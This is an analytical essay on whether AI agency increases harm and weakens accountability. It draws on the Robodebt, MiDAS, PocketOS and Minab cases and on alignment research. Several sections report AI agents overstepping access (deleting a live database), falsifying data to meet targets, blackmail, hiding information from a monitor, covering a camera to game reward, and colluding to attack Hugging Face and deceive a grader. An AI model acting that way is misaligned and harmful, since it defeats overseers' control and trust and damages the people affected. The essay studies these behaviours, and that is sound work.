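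In the furniture shop, the owner and the company that made the model are the same in all four deployments, yet the campaign is riskier than the draft. Looking only at the people in charge would miss this difference. Johnson and Verdicchio could explain it by what the owner decided to delegate. But a full description of that decision would mention the open-ended target, the missing approvals and the month without supervision, which are much of what Chan and colleagues mean by agency.

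## Whether removing human intermediaries increases harm

When the owner of the furniture shop goes on holiday, the software's decisions reach her customers with no human in between. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the system's impact has become more direct. While she was approving emails, she could catch an error such as the "weatherproof" chair. Her review also slowed the process, which gave faults time to show, and her working hours limited how many emails could go out in a day. A customer who objected could reach someone with the power to change the outcome.

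### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 40 through, and removing the reviewer lets all 100 through. A system that gets 0.2% of the decisions wrong lets 20 errors through without a reviewer.

| Share of decisions wrong | Errors made per day | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
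|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | No reviewer | 100 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 0.2% | 20 | No reviewer | 20 |

The effect of removing a human reviewer depends on the system's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a system makes N decisions with error rate e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors get through. For example, if a system makes 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, removing the reviewer raises the number that get through from 40 to 100. But organisations often drop the reviewer when they buy a better system. If the new system has a 0.2% error rate, 20 errors get through without a reviewer, which is fewer than the original 40 but more than the 8 that would get through if the reviewer stayed. The new system without a reviewer lets through fewer errors than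 the old one with a reviewer as long as the new system's error rate is below 0.4%.

Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If the reviewer of the weaker system overturns 1% of its 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 errors to the 40 that the reviewer misses. The total of 139 is more than there would be with no reviewer. If a wrong reversal does as much harm as a missed error, the reviewer reduces harm only if they overturn less than about 0.6% of the correct decisions.

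Review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes a decision, 10,000 decisions would occupy about 104 people for an eight-hour day. If an employer assigns only ten people, they will have less than thirty seconds for each decision, and c will probably fall. It may also fall as the software improves, because a reviewer who sees one error in every 500 decisions has little reason to stay alert.

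The formula leaves out scale. If a shortage of reviewers limited the system to 10,000 decisions a day, removing the reviewers lets the number of decisions, N, grow. At 100,000 decisions a day, the better system would let through 200 errors, five times as many as the weaker system did under review. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, are extreme cases of trading too fast for people to check each order.

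### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes a review of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

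The computer program had resolved 40,195 of these cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589 cases, an investigator became involved after the program raised the suspicion, and the agency reversed 44%. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier state review of a smaller set of cases had found a 93% error rate.

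The gap between 85% and 44% is some of the best available evidence that human involvement reduces harm, because the same agency handled both groups under the same law. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agency's announcement does not explain how cases were referred to investigators, who may have received the ones where fraud was already more likely.

The figures also cover only people who were penalized, so they omit anyone an investigator cleared. They measure the share of surviving accusations that were wrong, which is different from c. Suppose that 85% of the program's suspicions were false in both groups and that investigators upheld every true one. To bring the share of false findings down to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 86% of the false accusations, or roughly 62,000. The announcement gives no support for that number. Investigators may well have caught far fewer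 errors than the gap suggests, and nearly half of the penalties they let stand were wrong.

Most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received money to which they were not entitled but had not meant to commit fraud. A program can find a mismatch between two records, but telling a mistake from a lie usually requires a person to question the claimant. Appeals were a poor substitute for asking first, since they resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, compared with 62,784 in which the claimant never appealed.

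### Debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. According to the Australian Computer Society, the scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt where the result differed from what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income.

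Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as LSJ, a lawyers' journal, reports. In all, 526,000 people received notices. Staff would have needed about 26 years to review that many files at the old pace. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion.

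IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, as concluding that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did". The commission also found that the department issued debts based on incorrect data with no review, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

However, the calculation itself was unlawful. An official told to check each notice against the averaging rule would have approved nearly all of them, so c would have been close to zero. Staff would have caught the errors only if they had been free to ask for payslips or question the rule. Their slowness would have helped in any case, because a bad rule does much less damage when it is applied to 20,000 files a year than to 20,000 a week.

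More senior people also had chances to stop the scheme. It drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). Being able to hear objections did little good while those with authority were unwilling to act on them.

MiDAS and Robodebt both had direct impact but little else that Chan and colleagues count as agency. Dividing by 26 involves no planning, and the designers had specified the method completely. Direct impact can evidently be dangerous without the other three characteristics, at least when a government applies a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

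### An agent that deleted a company's data

Robodebt caused harm over years, but a software agent can cause harm in a single step. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In late April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

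The agent came across a mismatch in login credentials and dealt with it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some of these details come from the chatbot's own account. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

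According to Particle News, Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from copies held elsewhere. A person asked to approve "delete the volume that holds the live data" would very likely have refused. But a token with narrower permissions or a separate backup would also have prevented most of the damage, so the lack of human approval was only one of several causes.

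Railway responded by delaying deletions so that customers can undo them. Like a human intermediary, the delay provides time to catch a mistake, but nobody has to approve each action. This approach suits work where someone will notice the mistake before the delay ends, but it would not help after four thousand customers have read a misleading email.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a later, similar case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Such reports show that unsupervised agents can do serious damage. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, or whether it happens more often with agents than with people, because news outlets rarely report on agents that leave a database alone or employees who delete one by hand.

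### Reviewers who fail and machines that do better

The legal scholar Ben Green has made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the evidence he reviewed shows that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies depend on. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they are often wrong.

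Chan and colleagues cite Robinette and others (2016), who found that people in an emergency will follow a robot into further danger because they assume its designers were capable and responsible. A reviewer who trusts a program for the same reason will catch few of its errors.

Green also argues that requiring oversight can itself do harm, by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. In the worked example, an agency might reject a system that produces 100 errors a day, but adopt it if told that a person will check each decision. If that person catches 5% of the errors instead of the promised 60%, 95 errors a day still reach the public. Green would therefore have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on that oversight.

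This is a strong objection to assuming that c is high, but it gives no reason to think that c is always zero, and the Michigan figures suggest that it sometimes isn't. Green also doesn't conclude that governments should let the algorithms run alone. If a system is too unreliable to use with a weak reviewer, it is usually too unreliable to use without a reviewer.

Removing the human driver seems to have reduced harm in the case of driverless cars. According to Waymo's published safety analyses, its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the analyses cover many millions of miles and the difference is large.

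The same cars have made mistakes that few people would make. In 2025 Waymo issued a recall because some of them had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. Cars that run the same software can all repeat one error, whereas human drivers tend to make different ones. But people could still intervene across the fleet, and Waymo carried out the recall by updating the affected cars' software.

Waymo's record is a counterexample to any general claim that taking people out of a process makes it more harmful. It is weaker evidence about removing human reviewers, because the analysis compares Waymo's cars with human drivers who make all the decisions themselves. It doesn't show whether a Waymo car would be safer still with an attentive person ready to brake, or whether anyone could stay attentive through thousands of uneventful miles.

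### A human decision in name or in substance

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Most of what is known about the decision behind the strike comes from unnamed officials.

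American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the platform uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. People approved the strikes, so on paper the system had low directness of impact and would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop. Chan and colleagues cite autonomous weapons protocols that use such a rule to try to keep all agency with human controllers.

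In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic cannot know whether the military followed the principle without knowing how it used the models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that faster targeting could reduce the human decision to a "rubber stamp".

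Bloomberg's account of the unreleased Pentagon review, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), supports the warning. Officials described a series of failures that included relying too heavily on Maven. Databases still listed the site as a military facility, although a wall seems to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. At US Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team responsible for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

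Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed that its software was to blame. Even if both statements are true, the human check could still have failed. If the operators thought the software was checking the data, and the company thought the operators were, nobody was checking it.

CNN's sources give a different account. Senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, for reasons of "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. If so, the software's warnings worked, but people set them aside. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a system other than Maven, but only the Pentagon's report could confirm that.

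A human who formally makes a decision may have little influence on it. Someone who has a minute for each target, sees only the record the software relied on, and is under pressure to approve will change few outcomes. Judging how much reviewers mediate requires knowing how long they spend on a case, how often they reject a recommendation, and whether they see any information the software did not use. At Minab, a commercial satellite image would have been enough additional information, since one from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings.

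This does not show that AI caused the strike, or that slower human targeting would have avoided it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

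In response to Minab, Palantir added features that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program might be better than a hurried officer at spotting an old record, but it could miss the same errors as the system it checks.

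### The comparison that is missing

None of these cases isolates the effect of the reviewer. Michigan's investigators may have received different cases than the program did. Robodebt introduced a new method as well as removing staff, and Waymo replaced the driver. Before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. But a campaign's pace and purpose can change at the same time as its tools.

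A better test would use one system for one task and randomly assign cases to go ahead with or without human review. Researchers would then measure the resulting harm, such as wrongful debts paid or patients left untreated, rather than how often reviewers disagreed with the software. They would also need to count harm from delays and mistaken reversals. Reviewers would need to keep their normal workload, because people who know they are in a study may read more carefully. A third group of cases could get only a quick click of approval, to test whether nominal review is any better than none.

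Such a trial would need relatively few decisions if the errors were common. With about 3,000 decisions in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.4% at the usual standard of statistical significance. The system in the worked example makes more than enough decisions for this in a day. If the harm occurred once in a million decisions and review prevented the same share of it, each group would need about 30 million decisions.

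The trial would be unethical for missile strikes, and a benefits agency should not knowingly leave people with false debts. In both settings, researchers could instead give reviewers old cases whose facts are now known and count how many of the known errors they catch under realistic time limits. Companies could test agents on copies of their databases. These substitutes would measure c well but would miss some of what a person contributes in practice, such as answering the phone when someone calls to say that a debt is wrong.

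## Whether loose goals and long plans increase harm

Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, the furniture shop's campaign has a loosely worded goal and a month to pursue it. A loose goal can cause harm by leaving out something people value. Long plans can also be harmful, because mistakes build up or because some risky early moves become worthwhile when there is more time to benefit from them.

### What a goal leaves out

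The shop's owner asked for more sales but didn't mention that she also values her customers' trust. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied when this kind of omission becomes harmful. In their mathematical model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but physical limits prevent anyone from increasing all of them forever. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy until it can't increase it any further.

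Their main theorem has two conditions. Any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall very low. If both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, and the loss has no limit if the missing attribute can keep falling. The result holds for every fixed proxy that omits an attribute, whatever method the machine uses.

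A simple version has two attributes, sales (s) and trust (t), each on a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are bad. Suppose s + t can't exceed 4, so once the shop reaches that limit, each extra unit of sales reduces trust by one unit. The value to the owner is 2 − (½)ˢ − (½)ᵗ, so each extra unit of either attribute adds half as much as the one before, but the software maximises only sales.

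| Sales | Trust | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The campaign helps at first, and the owner would be pleased if she looked at the figures halfway. After sales reach 2, each further increase in sales helps her less than the accompanying loss of trust hurts her. She ends up where she started if trust can't fall below 0, but far worse off if it can fall to −4.

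The theorem describes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes, so a one-month campaign might stop before it does any damage. It also assumes that the machine pushes the proxy as far as possible, which few real systems can do. A more capable system gets closer to that limit, so the theorem is a reason to worry about capability as well as loose goals.

Underspecification is a lack of instructions about method, and such instructions can protect things that the objective omits. If the owner had allowed only accurate descriptions and listed prices, she would have protected much of her customers' trust without mentioning it.

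One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies works in a similar way. The machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. But nobody can list everything a system should leave alone. In their other remedy, the person changes the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. At the start of the example, a small increase in sales is worth 16 times as much as an equal increase in trust, so sales is a good target. Once sales and trust are both at 2, the two increases are worth the same, and the owner should stop the campaign or set a new goal.

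Updating the proxy goal works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person makes updates. A loose goal is therefore much more dangerous when nobody revisits it, for example while the owner is away.

### Scoring well in the wrong way

Reward hacking can happen when a measure omits something, gives it the wrong weight, or replaces it with a similar quantity that usually moves with it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to study the problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They trained agents on these rewards and then scored them on the true ones.

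The experiment varied the agents' capability by changing model size and, in some tests, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information. Depending on the simulation, the largest models had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. More capable agents usually scored higher on the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

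In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models merged their car onto a highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. Most of the cars were on the highway and kept moving fast, so average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because some people never got onto the road.

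The agents were small and ran in simulations, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. In four of the nine cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward. The study shows only that a flawed target can become more harmful as capability rises. It doesn't test whether goal-directedness increases harm, since every agent was trying to maximise a reward.

Later experiments changed the goal instead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file met the medical criteria. One model rewrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results and described the changes as corrections.

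Each scenario had two versions with the same files and tools. One ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only described the benefits of reaching it. Across both versions, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The direct order raised the rate for eight of the 12 models, lowered it for three and made no difference for one. The average increase was only about four percentage points, so a target can lead agents to commit violations even without a direct order.

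Neither version removed the target, so the experiment can't show how much of the misconduct the target caused. Li and colleagues also built loopholes into some scenarios, used other AI models as judges, and warn that their rates don't estimate how often such incidents happen in real deployments. But all 12 models had the same goals and permissions, so propensity must explain much of the range in their misconduct rates. Some highly capable models broke the rules often, while another never did in 80 runs.

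*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and others with Anthropic, put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In some versions, the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, or the company planned to replace the model. Models from every developer sometimes responded with blackmail or by leaking secrets, but none did so in a control version with neither pressure. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options, so they show that such conflicts can cause misconduct but not how often they would. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) similarly found that adding a long-term goal increased covert misbehaviour more than any other factor they varied, though they had chosen their scenarios because at least one model misbehaved in them.

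### How mistakes build up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 693 steps |
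| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a plan of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ, and the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When reliability is already high, making errors ten times rarer lets a system complete plans about ten times as long at the same success rate. Longer plans fail more often if reliability stays the same, but a more capable system may fail less often even on a longer plan.

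The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models did the first turn almost perfectly. But the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns.

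Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns reduced accuracy on later turns further. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering did not, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The simple formula was therefore too optimistic for some models in 2025, but developers had already found a way to reduce the problem.

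A plan can fail without causing harm, and length increases harm mainly when later steps depend on earlier ones and nobody checks the work in between. If each step is 99% reliable, 100 steps contain one mistake on average, whether they form a single plan or 100 separate jobs. If the shop's software sends 100 unrelated replies, one customer probably gets a bad answer. But if it gets the cost of timber wrong on the first day and bases every later price on that figure, that one mistake affects every sale.

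### When early moves pay off later

A longer planning horizon can also lead a system to cause harm even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose the shop's software could secretly pay a popular reviewer $100 to praise the chairs, which would bring in an extra $5 of profit a day. Over ten days the payment loses $50, so a system that plans ten days ahead will reject it. Over thirty days it gains $50, so a system that plans thirty days ahead will make the payment, even if profit is its only goal.

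In this example, influence over the reviewer is an instrumental goal, as money or access to other computers could be in others. More of these goals become worth pursuing as the planning horizon grows. The same reasoning underlies the concern that recommenders might change their users' tastes.

But a longer horizon also makes good investments worthwhile. A system that counts only this month's orders can gain by pressuring customers into purchases they will cancel next month. A system that counts net sales over a year would lose from those cancellations and from customers who never come back. Long plans are dangerous when the objective leaves out the harm done by an early move, as the shop's target leaves out the harm to readers deceived by the review.

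*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) states part of this argument as a theorem. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards that count towards its total. An agent trained only on the reward for its current step has no such incentive beyond that step, though it may still be able to set up a later advantage.

The Google DeepMind researchers used this result to design a training method called MONA. Ordinary training passes rewards from the end of a task back to the steps that led to it. MONA rewards each step separately and adds a supervisor's judgement of how useful that step looks for the future. The agent can still do a long task, but it relies on the supervisor's foresight instead of discovering for itself which steps lead to later reward.

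They compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing code:** a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training led it to write easy tests that poor code could pass. MONA produced lower scores during training but better programs, as judged by separate tests.
- **Assessing loans:** a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from an application and then make a decision from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality through the wording of the summary, without alerting a monitor. Changing only the nationality on the form made its decisions much less accurate. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA.
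- **Pushing blocks:** a simple agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With a short horizon the agent did the job properly. With a longer one it used a block to cover the camera so that it could score twice.

The block game has the same structure as the payment to the reviewer, because covering the camera takes time now and brings more reward later. These experiments are some of the most direct evidence that a longer planning horizon can increase harm. Within each setting, the researchers changed the planning horizon used in training but kept the task and feedback the same, so a difference in the underlying model can't explain the results.

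However, the evidence comes from very small tasks. The two settings with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to make cheating possible. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. In another version of the loan test, where the supervisor's approval depended on how decisions actually turned out, the hidden hints returned.

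MONA also has a drawback. An agent trained this way would probably never discover AlphaGo's move 37, because no human supervisor would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, but they think it could become worthwhile when AI finds strategies that people can't evaluate.

### Wrong goals or plain inconsistency

Many of these arguments assume that a system steadily pursues something. Systems can also fail by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error comes from each source. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

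error = bias² + variance

The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The rest is bias, which stays the same across attempts. Error-incoherence is zero for a model that always chooses the same wrong answer and high for one that keeps switching between answers.

This share can rise while a model improves. For example, a weak model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 50%. A stronger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has an error-incoherence of 80%, even though its total error is a quarter as large.

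The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks tend to be harder, they also compared attempts at the same task. Longer-than-usual attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

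Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent than those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

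Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This matters for systemic harm because errors in random directions mostly cancel out across a market. If 10,000 shops use software that overcharges each customer by $2, customers lose $20,000 in total after one sale at each shop. If the software is equally likely to overcharge or undercharge by $2, their total gain or loss will typically be about $200, though each customer still pays the wrong price.

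Whether an error is random or consistent also affects how to prevent harm. Averaging several attempts reduces random error but not consistent error, which goes in the same direction every time. Backups or delays limit the damage from a sudden mistake, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. But a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal might also work around a safeguard, so people would have to correct the goal or remove the access that makes the system dangerous.

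The study is less reassuring about loose goals than its conclusion might suggest. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that none had a seriously flawed objective. They worry that when people specify the objective badly, bias will dominate as models become more capable. The objective is badly specified in both the sales and trust example and the traffic simulation.

The measure also compares separate attempts, so it can miss purposeful behaviour within one attempt. If the shop's software bribed a reviewer in half its runs and published false discounts in the other half, the difference would count as variance even though the software pursued sales in every run. A share of errors doesn't measure their severity, so consistent pursuit of a wrong goal could be rare and still cause most of the harm.

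### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

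The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
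| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly to learn about the scoring program, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They also caution that the AI doing the analysis tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was studying.

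Most of the mechanisms described above seem to have contributed. The agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which is reward hacking. Their search for computing resources and login details looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal. Many agents could also run for days, which gave them time to benefit from early work.

Loose wording doesn't explain the attack, because each agent's prompt specified one particular weakness in the software to use and included a warning that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. But specifying the method had little effect when that method couldn't work. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to hack that way, and the agents assigned to them were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

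The attack is also hard to describe as random failure, because hundreds of agents divided up the work and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. Hägele and colleagues' warning about badly specified objectives fits the incident better than their general forecast does. Even so, many agents joined in without a clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, in case it turned up something useful.

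Because this was an incident and not an experiment, it can't show which factor mattered most. Nobody has run the same agents with only solvable tasks, shorter time limits or no way to communicate. The influence of other agents may have mattered, since more than 90% of those active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined the attack. One researcher suggested that earlier training to cooperate with other agents might explain why so many joined.

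The agents also misunderstood how the test worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they found a way to work out the answers without completing the tasks. They assumed that the scoring program would read their records and reject such answers, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have received full marks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

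## Whether accountability weakens as systems act more independently

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, ran them and set their test, so there was one obvious company to hold accountable. Most deployments divide these roles. If an email in the furniture shop's campaign misleads four thousand customers, the owner, the software vendor and the company that trained the model all contributed, though none of them wrote it.

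*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Someone is accountable if they have an enforceable obligation to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question, judge and possibly sanction them. Accountability can fail because too many people contributed to a harm, because nobody could foresee or control it, or because the wrong person has to answer for it. These problems depend on agency to different degrees.

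### Many hands, lack of foresight and the nearest worker

Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described the problem of "many hands" in computing in 1996. A company may have nobody responsible for every decision about a program. Separate teams and outside suppliers write its parts, it relies on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Cooper and colleagues find the same problem in machine learning, where one group chooses the data, another selects and trains the model, and a third monitors it after release. Many products also start from a model that another company trained. Bias can enter with the data and grow during later choices, but Cooper and colleagues think the technical challenge of tracing it can be met.

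The problem of many hands can arise without agency, since a simple scoring program can have as many contributors as an agent. But agency can add more of them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that divide a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. However, agents often leave written records. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' messages and reasoning, which gave them more evidence than they would usually have about a group of employees.

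Accountability can also weaken when no one can foresee what a system will do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If a user burns down a house with a normal candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's operator did nothing wrong. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap.

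This problem tends to grow with agency, because people have more to foresee when a system chooses its own methods over a long period. Learning can also cause it in systems with little agency, as in Matthias's example of software that wrongly diagnoses lung cancer. But he concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. This narrows the gap considerably, because a manufacturer can warn buyers or add a manual override without knowing which executive will be late.

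Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator shields the technology instead of a person. The same thing can happen with software that has no agency. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon, a faulty accounting program.

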